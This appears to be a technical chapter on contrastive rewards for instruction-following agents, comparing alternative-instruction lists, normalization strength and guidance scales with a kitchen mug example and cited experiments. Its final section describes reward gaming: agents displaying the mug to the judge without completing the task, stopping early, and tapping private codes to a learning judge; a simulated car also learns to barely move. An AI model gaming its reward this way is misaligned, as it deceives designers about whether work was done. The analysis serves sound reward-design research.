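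Scoring a trajectory is easier than finding one because the agent has already acted, so the judge doesn't have to search for the outcome the speaker most likely wanted. It needs the probability that a speaker who wanted the observed outcome would have given this instruction, multiplied by the probability that anyone would want that outcome. If the reward is the logarithm of L1, the total over all outcomes cancels when comparing attempts at the same instruction from the same starting scene, just as the instruction prior did. The judge still has to compute the sum over alternative sentences. With a short list of sentences, it can do this by estimating the literal listener's probability of the observed outcome under each one.

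## Choosing the alternative instructions

A contrastive score depends on the other instructions on the list, so changing the list can change what the agent learns. Suppose an agent in the kitchen receives B, "put the red mug in the sink", and an ideal judge treats every listed instruction as equally likely. The score for behaviour τ is then p(τ|B) divided by the sum of p(τ|i) over every instruction i on the list.

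The table compares the original list with three altered ones. The original alternatives are A, "go to the counter", and C, "put the blue mug in the sink". D is "put both mugs in the sink". An agent given D moves both mugs 85% of the time. It moves only the red mug 5% of the time, moves only the blue mug 5% of the time, and stands at the counter the remaining 5%. B′, "place the red cup in the basin", means the same as B and leads to the same behaviour.

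| Instructions on the list | R: red mug into the sink | M: both mugs into the sink | S: stand at the counter | X: hold up the red mug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| A, B | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C, B′ | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

M completes B whatever is on the list, but its score ranges from 0.13 to 0.75. Without C on the list, no other instruction involves the blue mug, so moving it lowers the agent's score only a little. With D on the list, moving both mugs scores slightly less than standing at the counter, so an agent that can't yet tell the mugs apart scores higher by not trying. The pragmatic listener had the same weakness, because its inference from "red mug" nearly disappeared once the speaker could also say "only the red mug".

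### What each kind of alternative catches

The next table gives the score for B when the list has only one alternative. It adds two instructions, E and N. E is "pick up the red mug". An agent given E ends up holding the mug (X) 80% of the time, stands at the counter 10% of the time, does R 5% of the time, and does M 5% of the time. N is "wait at the counter", which always leads to S.

| The only alternative | R | U: blue mug into the sink | M | S | X |
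| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: go to the counter | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| C: blue mug in the sink | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| D: both mugs in the sink | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| E: pick up the red mug | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| N: wait at the counter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

No single alternative catches everything.

**Random other tasks** are the easiest alternatives to get, because a training program already has a catalogue of them. They are enough to detect an agent that is plainly doing something else, but they usually miss one that finds the right object and does nothing useful with it. Suppose the instruction involves a red mug, and so do five of the other 999 instructions in the catalogue. A list of three random alternatives will include one of those five only about 1.5% of the time. With any other list, touching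 the mug is enough to identify the instruction.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, use random tasks to train a model that predicts a robot's progress from a video and an instruction. For a matching video of T frames, the correct progress at frame t is t/T. For a video of a different task it is always zero. Training minimises

Σ [P(t) − t/T]² + Σ P′(t)²

where P is the predicted progress for the matching video and P′ the prediction for the other one. The zero applies even when the two tasks overlap. A video of an arm lifting a mug onto a shelf counts as no progress towards putting the mug in the sink, although the arm had to pick up the mug in both cases.

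**Small edits** change one part of the true instruction and mostly test that part. Changing the colour catches an agent that moves the wrong mug, and changing the direction ("take the red mug out of the sink") catches one that does the task backwards. Changing the order catches an agent that does the steps in the wrong sequence, and changing the quantity catches one that moves too much.

Changing the colour in the instruction does little to catch an agent that only shows the right object, because a close view of the red mug is enough to distinguish "red mug" from "blue mug". If the alternative changes the destination to the shelf instead, showing the mug no longer helps the agent. Small edits are also poor at catching an agent that does nothing. Standing at the counter scores 0.50 against C, because an agent given C stands there just as often as one given the original instruction. It scores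 0.80 against D, because an agent given D rarely stands there.

**Instructions written by a language model** for the same scene can combine several of these edits. *RoboReward* starts from a video of a robot succeeding. A vision-language model describes the video in detail, and a language model proposes instructions for which the same video would be a partial success or a failure. If the robot put a pepper in a pot on the stove, the video is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did move the pepper, and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". The judge trained on these examples sees one instruction at a time and scores the attempt from 1 to 5, so the alternatives affect only its training.

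A language model can generate mix-ups that no fixed rule would produce. But it works from a description of a success, so the mix-ups it generates won't necessarily include the odd things a half-trained agent does.

**Instructions for the agent's default behaviour** fill some of that gap. A designer can run the agent before training, see what it does regardless of the instruction, and write an instruction that asks for exactly that. In the kitchen, this instruction is A, because standing at the counter is the agent's most common behaviour across the three original instructions. Adding A to a list that contains only B and C lowers the score for standing there from 0.50 to 0.16. But the default can change during training. If the agent later starts habitually moving both mugs, D describes its default instead of A.

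"Do nothing" and "explore" are general versions of the same idea. "Do nothing" identifies an agent that stays still, and "explore the kitchen" identifies one that wanders past every object without using any. Neither helps determine which task the agent is doing. If N is the only alternative, an agent that chooses the wrong mug still gets a perfect score.

An agent may learn to do nothing when the description of success doesn't require any action. In *VLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) trained cars in a driving simulator with several rewards based on CLIP. One existing reward penalised images that resembled a collision, which a car could avoid by hardly moving. In tests, the car trained with it averaged 0.17 km/h and completed none of the ten routes. A car trained with a version of the reward from Baumli and colleagues averaged 0.53 km/h and also completed none. Huang and colleagues'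 own method tied the score to speed, so a car on a clear road had to drive fast to earn a high reward.

Combining different kinds of alternative works well in the kitchen example. With A, B, C and E on the list, R scores 0.83, M 0.38, S 0.15, X 0.04 and U 0.03, so the two behaviours that complete B now rank above the three that don't. But choosing this list required knowing all five behaviours in advance, and E catches X only because someone had already thought of that way to cheat.

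### Alternatives that are also correct

If the judge picks a paraphrase of the true instruction, B, counting this as an error penalises the agent for succeeding. In the first table, adding B′, a paraphrase of B, lowers the score for the correct behaviour, R, from 0.90 to 0.47. With an exact judge, a perfect paraphrase can't change which behaviour ranks highest, because it always gets the same share as B. But it limits the score to 0.50 and cuts R's lead over M from 0.47 to 0.17. It also makes R fail any fixed threshold above 0.47, and a judge that must name one instruction will pick the wrong wording about half the time. Adding the shares of B and B′ fixes these problems and gives R a score of 0.94.

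Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 5 to 10 extra wordings for each task in their demonstrations, and rightly trained the reward model to treat all of them as correct.

Subgoals are harder to classify. Putting the red mug in the sink involves picking it up, so a judge that checks only whether the behaviour satisfies each instruction will accept both B and E for R. A judge that picks the instruction that best explains the whole trajectory should prefer B, since an agent told only to pick up the mug would usually stop there. For that judge, E is one of the most useful alternatives on the list. The prompt should therefore call for the best explanation of everything the agent did.

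Other instructions are satisfied by only some successful attempts. M satisfies B, C and D, while R satisfies only B. A designer who lists C and D has in effect decided that the person minds if the blue mug moves.

### Alternatives that are too easy to rule out

If there is no plant in the kitchen, a judge can reject "water the plant" from the first frame. If B is listed with three impossible instructions, it will score near 1 whatever the agent does. The test by Lubana and colleagues that replaced objects in the instruction may have had this problem.

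Making the alternatives by small edits to the original instruction can also give away the answer. Suppose the list is "put the red mug in the sink", "put the blue mug in the sink", "put the red mug on the shelf" and "put the red plate in the sink". The words "red", "mug" and "sink" each appear in three of the four instructions, and only the first contains all three, so a judge can identify it as the original without seeing the trajectory. Using every combination of two colours and two destinations avoids this, because each of the four instructions could equally well be the original.

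Style can also reveal the true instruction if people wrote the true instructions and a model wrote the others. *RoboReward* used a model to correct the spelling of the original instructions, one of which began "palce dishes". Otherwise its judge might have learned that misspelled instructions usually go with successful videos. A designer can check for clues like this by giving the judge the list of instructions with a blank video. Without such clues, the judge should do no better than chance.

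### Filtering the list

A program can remove paraphrases by applying Berkovitch's rule for matching goals, under which two instructions match if any reasonable way of achieving either would also achieve the other. B and B′ match. D does not match B because moving only the red mug achieves B but not D, and E does not match B because holding the mug achieves E but not B. The program can then remove impossible instructions by checking them against the first frame.

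Alternatives that a good demonstration of the true instruction also satisfies can be removed before training starts. R does not satisfy C or D, so both would stay on the list. This is safer than removing every alternative that the agent's own attempt satisfies, which would reward the agent for satisfying as many instructions as possible. For example, when the agent moves both mugs, that filter would delete C, and the score for M would rise from 0.43 to 0.75.

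*RoboReward* filters its generated examples with a vision-language model, which rejects instructions that make no sense for the video or have the wrong score. People then checked every example in the test set and discarded the ones they disagreed with. Nobody checked the training set this way, and the researchers accept that it contains some errors.

### Keeping the same list or drawing a new one

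A fixed list, like the one Baumli and colleagues used, keeps the reward consistent. But its gaps are fixed too, so an agent has all of training to find them. If C is missing, the agent can keep being rewarded for moving both mugs until training ends.

Drawing new alternatives closes some of these gaps on average but makes the reward noisier. The noise is especially harmful when the training algorithm compares attempts scored against different lists of alternatives. Suppose the agent stands at the counter in one attempt and moves both mugs in another. If the program scores the first attempt against C alone and the second against D alone, standing still gets 0.50 and completing the task gets 0.15. With GRPO, the program can avoid this by drawing one new list for each group of attempts.

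### What the ablations isolate

Most available ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much it contributed) concern reward models trained on mismatched pairs. They usually test whether such pairs help at all, and few test which mismatches work best.

*RoboReward* combines its swapped instructions with shortened videos, which keep the true instruction but stop before the robot finishes. The table shows the average error on the 1-to-5 scale for a model with 4 billion parameters. RoboArena is a collection of real robot attempts, both successes and failures, scored by people.

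| Training data | All test sets | RoboArena only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the model as released) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successful demonstrations and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus swapped instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus swapped instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training with swapped instructions reduced the error by 0.375, and adding shortened videos reduced it by another 0.230. No run used shortened videos alone, so they might have achieved much of the first reduction too. Training without either made the model worse than the released version, probably because every demonstration had the top score and the model learned to give high scores to similar videos.

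The improvement appeared only on test sets that the same pipeline had helped to create. On the real failures in RoboArena, neither addition made much difference. This suggests that swapped instructions train a model to detect when a video shows the wrong task, which is a different skill from detecting a failed attempt at the right one.

The 8-billion-parameter version worked well as a reward on a real robot arm. Success rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person supplied the reward, success reached 75% and 90% on the same tasks. But no robot learned from a version trained without swapped instructions, so these results don't show how much the swapped instructions contributed.

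Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, kept the instructions the same and varied the failed attempts. They adapted Robometer, an existing reward model, using failures from one of four sources: an operator guiding the arm by hand, the robot's own attempts, videos of people, and simulation. Across three real tasks, robots trained with the original Robometer succeeded 40% of the time on average. Robots trained with the adapted versions averaged between 60% and 73%, so all four sources helped, including those whose failures are easier to collect.

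The original model did worst at stacking cups. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and the model estimated about 50% progress before any cup had moved. Training the robot with these estimates as the reward lowered its success rate from 45% to 5%. Adding "unstack the cups" as an alternative might have exposed the error, since that instruction fits the opening scene equally well.

More failures did not always help. Ten of the robot's own attempts per task improved Robometer about as much as five hand-guided ones, but twenty made it worse than no adaptation. The models with more data also trained for longer, so the decline could come from either the extra data or the longer training. Accuracy on recorded videos was also a poor guide to how well a robot would learn. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the better of two accuracy measures correlated only 0.40 with the robot's success,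 which was not statistically significant. The corresponding correlation in *RoboReward* was 0.83, but it was measured in simulation.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their model could rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at unfamiliar tasks. Its rank correlation with the correct order was 0.82. The training also included rewound videos, in which the robot appears to undo its progress. The correlation fell to 0.56 without these videos and to 0.62 without the paraphrases. The researchers never tested the model without the mismatched pairs, so the effect of those pairs is unknown. In a simulated test on eight new tasks, robots trained with the full method succeeded 79% of the time, about twice as often as with the best alternative reward. In both cases, a person or the simulator also signalled success.

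Sometimes the useful comparison is between two moments in the same video. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, trained one model with several published objectives, using the same robot demonstrations each time. The simplest was a triplet loss:

max(0, similarity of instruction to earlier frame − similarity of instruction to later frame + margin)

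This loss is zero once the later frame matches the instruction better than the earlier one by at least the margin. On three unfamiliar tasks, the resulting model identified which of two moments had the higher true reward 68.9% of the time, compared with 66.4% for R3M, the next-best objective, and 52.1% for LIV, the most complex one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The triplet loss uses no mismatched instructions, while R3M and LIV both include frames from other videos. This comparison doesn't show that mismatches are harmful, because the objectives differ in several other ways, and LIV was unstable and needed a different learning rate. The test also compared only moments under the correct instruction, so being able to reject a wrong one did not help a model. The "temporal contrastive" reward in *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) likewise compares two moments under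 a single instruction.

Huang and colleagues tested whether a driving reward needs an alternative description. Their positive description was a clear road with no accidents, and their negative one was two cars that had collided. The language part of the reward was half the image's similarity to the positive description minus half its similarity to the negative one. Cars trained with only the positive description completed 75% of test routes, those with only the negative one 77%, and those with both 93%. This is good evidence for using both descriptions, but the researchers did not try different negative ones.

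If an alternative is missing, the comparison can fail to detect bad behaviour. In one example, neither description mentioned leaving the road. When a car left the road, its similarity to both descriptions fell, so the difference hardly changed. The full reward needed separate measurements of the car's position and direction to penalise this.

Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) tested the choice of negatives most directly, in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*. They trained a reward model to tell correct mathematics solutions from incorrect ones. An additional objective made the model's internal representations of different points in a correct solution more similar to each other and less similar to those in a negative example. The negative was either a wrong solution to the same problem or a random solution to any problem. The table gives the probability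 that a correct solution scores higher than an incorrect one.

| Negatives in the additional objective | GSM8K | MATH | Average of five other test sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No additional objective | 0.805 | 0.618 | 0.797 |
| Wrong solutions to the same problem | 0.852 | 0.708 | 0.835 |
| Random solutions | 0.801 | 0.626 | 0.767 |

With random solutions, the additional objective made almost no difference on the first two sets and lowered the score on four of the other five. A random solution is usually about something else, so a model can reject it by topic without checking the reasoning, just as a judge can reject "water the plant" without watching the mug. The comparison may not isolate the effect of random negatives, because the description of the results suggests that Nath and colleagues also randomised the positive examples. Also, the negatives were solutions, which correspond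 to trajectories rather than instructions.

The chart captioner trained with *LineupRL* wrote worse captions when its distractors were random, which is evidence for the same conclusion. In that case, the distractors were the alternatives, and they were part of the reward.

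## How strongly to normalize

An agent told to put the red mug in the sink (B) should not earn much for standing at the counter (S), which it does under every instruction. Nor should it earn much for holding up the mug forever (X), which it does only under this one. Correcting for the alternatives makes S score worse compared with the other behaviours but makes X score better, so a designer may want to apply only part of the correction. The normalization strength, λ (lambda), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much:

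score = log p(τ|i) − λ × log Σⱼ p(j) p(τ|j)

The sum covers every instruction j the agent might have received, and equals p(τ), the overall probability of the trajectory. At λ = 0 the score does not depend on how common the behaviour is under other instructions, and at λ = 1 it is the PMI. The table gives the scores for B in the kitchen.

| Trajectory | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
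| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R: red mug into the sink | −0.51 | −0.08 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| M: both mugs into the sink | −1.90 | −1.32 | −0.75 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| S: stand at the counter | −1.61 | −1.45 | −1.29 | −1.13 | −0.97 |
| X: hold up the red mug | −3.51 | −2.28 | −1.06 | 0.16 | 1.39 |
| U: blue mug into the sink | −3.91 | −3.49 | −3.08 | −2.66 | −2.24 |

Every score rises with λ, and the rarest behaviour rises fastest. Two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ tie when

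λ = [log p(τ₁|i) − log p(τ₂|i)] / [log p(τ₁) − log p(τ₂)]

For M and S this is log(0.15/0.20) / log(0.10/0.525), or 0.17, and above it carrying both mugs ranks above standing still. For X and R it is log(0.03/0.60) / log(0.0075/0.18), or 0.94, and above it showing the mug ranks above moving it. Any λ between 0.17 and 0.94 therefore puts both pairs in the right order, but X ranks above M once λ exceeds 0.62, so only values between 0.17 and 0.62 rank both behaviours that complete B above all three that don't.

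This range depends on the table. If the agent behaves as before but receives "go to the counter" only 10% of the time and each mug instruction 45% of the time, standing at the counter becomes less common overall, and the range moves to between 0.45 and 0.69. A λ of 0.4 worked before but now ranks S above M. The range can also vanish. If the agent does X in 15% of its attempts at B and R in 48%, X beats M at every λ above zero, while M still needs a λ of at least 0.17 to beat S.

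The raw instruction likelihood belongs at λ = 1, even though it has had no explicit correction. For a single instruction, log p(i|τ) differs from the PMI only by a constant. A judge that reports p(i|τ) exactly therefore needs a second quantity to get below λ = 1. Li and colleagues, who used this family of scores to choose chatbot replies, rewrote it with Bayes' rule. With the instruction in place of the message and the trajectory in place of the reply, their result is

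(1 − λ) log p(τ|i) + λ log p(i|τ) − λ log p(i)

The last term is constant for a given instruction. The judge can supply p(i|τ), and the agent's action probabilities can supply p(τ|i). But the p(τ|i) term rewards the agent for whatever it already tends to do when given the instruction.

### Settings that resemble λ

λ most closely resembles the weight that Fried and colleagues put on the speaker's score when choosing routes and actions in their 2017 work. They multiplied the listener's probability, raised to the power 1 − λ, by the speaker's probability, raised to the power λ. The logarithm of this product is Li and colleagues' formula without its constant. The match is only approximate because the listener and speaker were trained separately, so their probabilities need not obey Bayes' rule. In their later system for real buildings, Fried and colleagues got the lowest navigation error with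 a weight of 0.95, applied to routes that the follower had already selected.

In the pragmatic model, α controls how consistently the speaker chooses the best sentence. Applied to trajectories, the score becomes p(τ|i)^α divided by the sum of p(τ|j)^α over the listed instructions. X scores 1.00 at every positive α, because no other instruction leads to it. A higher α sharpens the comparison, but the score is always fully normalized over the alternatives, so no value of α can put R above X.

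The softmax temperature is the inverse of this setting, because dividing log-probabilities by a temperature T raises the probabilities to the power 1/T. At a low temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the strongest alternative instruction, while at a high temperature it depends on the average of all the alternatives. The choice of temperature can matter when one alternative is very similar to the agent's instruction and many others are irrelevant, but it does not help with X.

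A success threshold cannot change how behaviours are ranked. Baumli and colleagues varied the threshold of their reward on a fixed set of recordings. Raising a threshold usually trades recall (the share of real successes that earn a reward) for precision (the share of rewards that go to real successes). In the kitchen example, though, R scores 0.90 on the three-way choice and X scores 1.00, so X passes any threshold that R passes.

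Lin and colleagues weaken a different correction by dividing a caption's probability by its prior raised to a power between 0 and 1. The best power is 0 if captions are as common in the test as in the model's training data, and 1 if all captions in the test are equally common. For an agent with a single instruction, the choice of power doesn't change the ranking of trajectories, because the instruction's prior is the same for all of them.

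Mixing in a direct question about completion works better, because it adds information that the comparison lacks. Suppose a completion judge gives R and M a score of 1 and the other behaviours 0, and the reward is w times this score plus 1 − w times the three-way choice probability. R beats X once w exceeds 0.09, and M beats X once w exceeds 0.36. Raising w further never ranks a failure above a success. If the judge mistakenly gives X 0.5 because the mug is right above the sink, M beats X only when w exceeds 0.53. The choice of w therefore matters mainly because the completion judge makes mistakes.

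### Goal-baseline regularization

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) tested an adjustable correction to a reward that agents trained on. The reward used CLIP, which turns an image or a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. The basic reward is the similarity between the current image and a description of the goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The correction adds a baseline description of the scene in its default state, here "a humanoid robot".

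Let s, g and b be the vectors for the image, the goal and the baseline, each scaled to length one, and let L be the line through b and g. The regularized reward is

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α proj_L(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

where proj_L(s) is the point on the line closest to s, and the double bars mean length. This α has nothing to do with the speaker's α. The formula is easier to read if the distance from the image to the goal is split into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it:

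R(s) = 1 − ½ [(distance along L)² + (1 − α)² × (distance from L)²]

At α = 0, both parts count in full, and the reward is the ordinary similarity. At α = 1, only progress along the line from baseline to goal counts, which removes the effect of a strange background but also of anything important that the two descriptions miss. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore left α adjustable, and report that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

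The benefit for trained agents was less clear. In one simple test, a car has to reach the top of a hill. With realistic textures, a larger α made the reward rise more smoothly towards the goal, and agents succeeded every time for most values of α. Without those textures, no agent learned the task. For the kneeling robot, the researchers measured how closely the reward tracked human labels of which images showed kneeling. Regularization improved the match, especially for smaller CLIP models. But agents trained with the largest model already knelt in 100% of attempts without regularization, so their success rate could not improve.

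Three other tasks did leave room for improvement: standing with hands on hips, crossing the arms and standing on one leg. On these tasks, an α of 0.2 gave results similar to no regularization, and values of 0.4 and 0.6 gave worse ones. This evidence is limited, because one of the researchers judged the videos and the one-leg task may be impossible for a simulated robot with round feet. Still, a reward that agreed better with labelled images did not reliably produce a better agent.

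Like normalizing with λ, the method discounts what a default state has in common with the goal. But it doesn't measure how often the agent does something under other instructions, so its α cannot be converted into a λ.

### Too much contrast in captions

Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision*, varied λ almost exactly as in the kitchen, with a caption in place of the trajectory. Their model had to describe a bird so that readers would not confuse it with a similar species. It chose the caption with the highest value of

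log p(caption|target) − λ log p(caption|distractor)

The scale is reversed in the original notation, where 1 means no contrast, so each value here is one minus the original value. A single distractor also replaces the average over all alternatives.

With no contrast, the model described a hummingbird by its long, pointed bill, which many hummingbirds have. At strengths of 0.3 and 0.5, it mentioned features such as the red throat. At very high strengths, it used rare words and badly formed sentences, and once repeated "green green green". As λ increased, the captions became more similar to human descriptions written for the same purpose, then less similar. With the λ that performed best on a validation set, the similarity score on new examples was 18.4, compared with 12.3 without contrast.

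The researchers then used a λ of 0.7 to caption everyday photographs. People saw a caption and chose which of two similar photographs it described. They were right 89.0% of the time, compared with 74.6% for ordinary captions. On harder pairs, whose ordinary captions overlapped most, contrast raised accuracy from 52.5% to 74.1%. This is good evidence that strong contrast can help people identify a target.

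The right strength depends on the distractor. When Vedantam and colleagues used a random photograph as the distractor instead of a similar one, the captions became less relevant and less grammatical. The right strength also depends on how the program searches. Too much contrast did less damage when the program generated ordinary captions and then reranked them than when it applied the contrast to every word. An agent in reinforcement learning is closer to the second case, because it isn't limited to a set of ordinary attempts.

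### Guidance for robots that follow instructions

Robot policies raise the same issue from the other side. A policy trained on demonstrations may learn to do whatever the scene suggests and ignore the instruction. One remedy, classifier-free guidance, runs the policy with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. *ACG* (2025) writes the guided probability of an action a as proportional to

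p(a|scene, instruction) × [p(a|scene, instruction) / p(a|scene)]^g

Taking logarithms and dividing by 1 + g gives the λ family for a single action, with λ = g / (1 + g). Many researchers report the scale ω = 1 + g, so λ = 1 − 1/ω. A scale of 1 gives λ = 0, which means no correction, while 1.5 gives 0.33 and 3 gives 0.67. No finite scale reaches λ = 1. The conversion is only a rough guide, because guidance acts on one short stretch of movement at a time, and some systems apply the formula to the movements themselves instead of their log-probabilities.

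Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested robots on unfamiliar instructions in familiar simulated scenes. Without guidance, the policy π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of attempts and the task it had learned for that scene in 60.9%. They trained a second policy that receives the scene but not the instruction, and used it as the baseline for guidance. At a guidance scale of 1.5, completion of the new task rose to 21.7% and completion of the old task fell to 36.2%.

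Fang and colleagues also recorded whether the gripper touched the right object. For an older policy, π0, guidance towards what the instruction singles out raised the rate from 28.8% to 37.3%, but success rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%. Higher guidance scales kept reducing the old habit but eventually made the movements less accurate. The best scale was 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied more heavily on the scene.

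Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran the most detailed comparison of strengths. They tested the original instructions and eight altered versions, made by rewording the instructions or by shuffling, masking or removing words. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the scale converted to λ.

| Scale | λ | π0, original instructions | π0, average of all versions | π0.5, average of all versions |
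| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 92.5 | 67.4 | 84.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 90.7 | 64.5 | 84.4 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 89.5 | 60.2 | 83.7 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 82.0 | 51.1 | 82.3 |

The weaker policy, π0, lost a quarter of its average success between the lowest and highest scale, while π0.5 hardly changed. π0.5 did worse mainly when the instruction was nearly unreadable. With 80% of the words masked, its success fell from 72.2% to 55.7%. A strong correction amplifies the policy's interpretation of the instruction, even when that interpretation is wrong.

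π0 averaged 52.4% without guidance and did much better at a scale of 1.25, but much of that gain came from blank instructions, where success rose from 25.2% to about 63%. With a blank instruction, the two predictions should be identical and guidance should have no effect, so this part of the gain probably has another cause, such as a difference in training. The comparison between scales is therefore more informative than the comparison with no guidance.

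The baseline can matter as much as the strength. *CogACT2* (2026) compared two baselines at a scale of 1.5, using a robot policy trained on tidy scenes and tested on randomly varied ones. Removing only the instruction from the baseline raised success from 70.7% to 74.0%, while removing the images as well raised it only to 70.9%. A judge's estimate of p(τ) should likewise keep the scene fixed and vary only the instruction. *Habilis-β* (2026) reports that strong guidance can make a robot's motion too aggressive, and scales the guided output back to the size of the ordinary output. This limits the movement's size but does not change its direction.

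### Choosing a value

The usual way to choose λ is to try several values on held-out examples and keep the best. For an agent's reward, this requires trajectories that people or a program have labelled as complete or incomplete, and estimates of p(τ|i) for every instruction. The designer can then pair complete trajectories with incomplete ones at random and measure how often the complete one scores higher. For B in the kitchen, this happens 84% of the time at λ = 0, 88% at λ = 1, and 100% when λ is between 0.17 and 0.62.

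An average of this kind can hide a rare failure. At λ = 0.8 the average is still 98%, although X scores higher than M. A small sample can hide the failure completely. In 50 attempts at B, there is about a one in five chance that the agent never does X, and every λ from 0.17 to 1 then looks perfect.

Vedantam and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, Fried and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all tuned their strengths on held-out data. Li and colleagues found that roughly equal weights for the two directions, or a λ near 0.5, scored best on the standard measure of overlap with human replies. These systems chose captions, routes or replies, and none trained an agent on the resulting score. Rocamonde and colleagues did train agents, at several strengths, but their reward compared an image with two descriptions instead of inferring the instruction.

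Choosing λ by **worst-case performance** protects better against rare failures. The designer sorts the labelled trajectories by type, such as doing nothing, moving the wrong object, or showing the right object without using it. For each λ, the designer finds the smallest gap in score between any type that completes the task and any type that doesn't, then picks the λ that makes this gap largest. In the kitchen example that λ is 0.45, where M scores 0.45 nats above both S and X. If X makes up 15% of attempts at B, as in the earlier variation, the smallest gap is never positive, so the designer can see that changing λ alone won't fix the score. Like the choice of alternative instructions, this method works only if someone already knows about X.

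**A schedule** changes λ during training. An untrained agent mostly stands around, so λ should start high enough that generic behaviour isn't rewarded. Once the agent reliably acts on the right object, the greater danger is that it will make its goal obvious without achieving it, so λ should be lower. The designer would need to check completion independently throughout training to know when to lower λ. The program should use the same λ for all the attempts it compares, since changing λ changes their scores.

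Experiments with text give little reason to build the correction into training. *Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2018) notes that subtracting λ log p(reply) in the training objective does not make replies more varied. Vedantam and colleagues also trained on their contrastive objective and found no significant improvement in their first experiments. Both kinds of model learned from human-written examples rather than from rewards for their own attempts, so the results may not carry over to an agent. Still, they suggest that a λ that works for choosing among finished attempts needs a separate test before it is used in training.

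## When agents make their goal obvious instead of achieving it

A contrastive reward is higher when an agent's behaviour is better evidence of which instruction it received. Completing the task is usually good evidence, but other behaviour can be better. Suppose the instruction is "put the red mug in the sink" (B). An agent that puts the mug in the sink (R) scores 0.90 in the three-way choice, because agents with the other two instructions occasionally do that too. An agent that holds the mug up to the camera over the sink and never lets go (X) scores 1.00, because this leaves no doubt about its instruction.

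The judge infers the right instruction, but the score is still wrong because the designer wanted the mug in the sink. A more accurate judge would therefore not help here, though it would help with most of the errors in earlier sections.

Several kinds of behaviour can be distinctive without completing the task, and they call for different remedies. The mildest is exaggeration. An agent that reaches for the red mug in a wide arc, well away from the blue one, shows early which mug it wants. This wastes time, but the agent may still put the mug in the sink. In X, a display aimed at the judge replaces the task altogether. Miming putting the mug down would be another such display.

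An agent may also avoid useful steps that other tasks share. If dirty plates fill the sink, the agent has to move them before it can do its task, but moving plates also fits the instruction "empty the sink". A judge that scores every step would then lower the reward for a necessary step. The agent may also stop once its goal is clear, because continuing adds almost nothing to its reward and risks an accident that makes the judge less certain.

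Private codes are harder to spot. An agent given B could tap the counter twice, and one given "put the blue mug in the sink" (C) could tap it three times. The taps mean nothing to a newcomer, so such a code works best with a judge that learns alongside the agent. A fixed judge is vulnerable only to codes it already happens to associate with the right instruction. An agent that can write can more easily put the instruction into the record.

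### Robots that exaggerate their movements

Roboticists have deliberately trained robots to make their goals recognizable, because a person clearing a table with a robot needs to know which object it is reaching for. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people tend to confuse. Motion is legible if an observer can infer the goal from it, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. These properties correspond to p(i|τ) and p(τ|i) respectively, and the paper's experiments confirmed that they can conflict.

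Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, turned legibility into something a robot can maximise. Their model observer expects efficient movement, so a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost. If the robot started at S and has reached Q, the probability of goal G is

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) × P(G)

where V_G(q) is the lowest cost of getting from q to G. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels. A goal becomes more probable when the robot's movement has made it cheaper to reach. The legibility of a whole path is the average probability of the true goal G* over time:

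Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the total time, so that early clues count for more.

A small example shows why this produces exaggeration. Suppose two equally likely goals are side by side, 2 units apart, and each move carries a penalty of half the square of its length. The log odds of the true goal are then twice the distance the robot has moved sideways towards it. Moving half a unit gives the true goal a probability of 0.73. Moving one unit raises this to 0.88 and, if the robot started midway between the goals, brings it level with the true one. Moving two units raises the probability to 0.98, even though it takes the robot well past the goal.

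A wider swing always scores higher, and Dragan and Srinivasa proved that in such cases optimisation can make the path arbitrarily unpredictable. Nobody had programmed the robot to exaggerate. When the researchers added an obstacle, the robot moved closer to it than people would expect, because that made the goal clearer.

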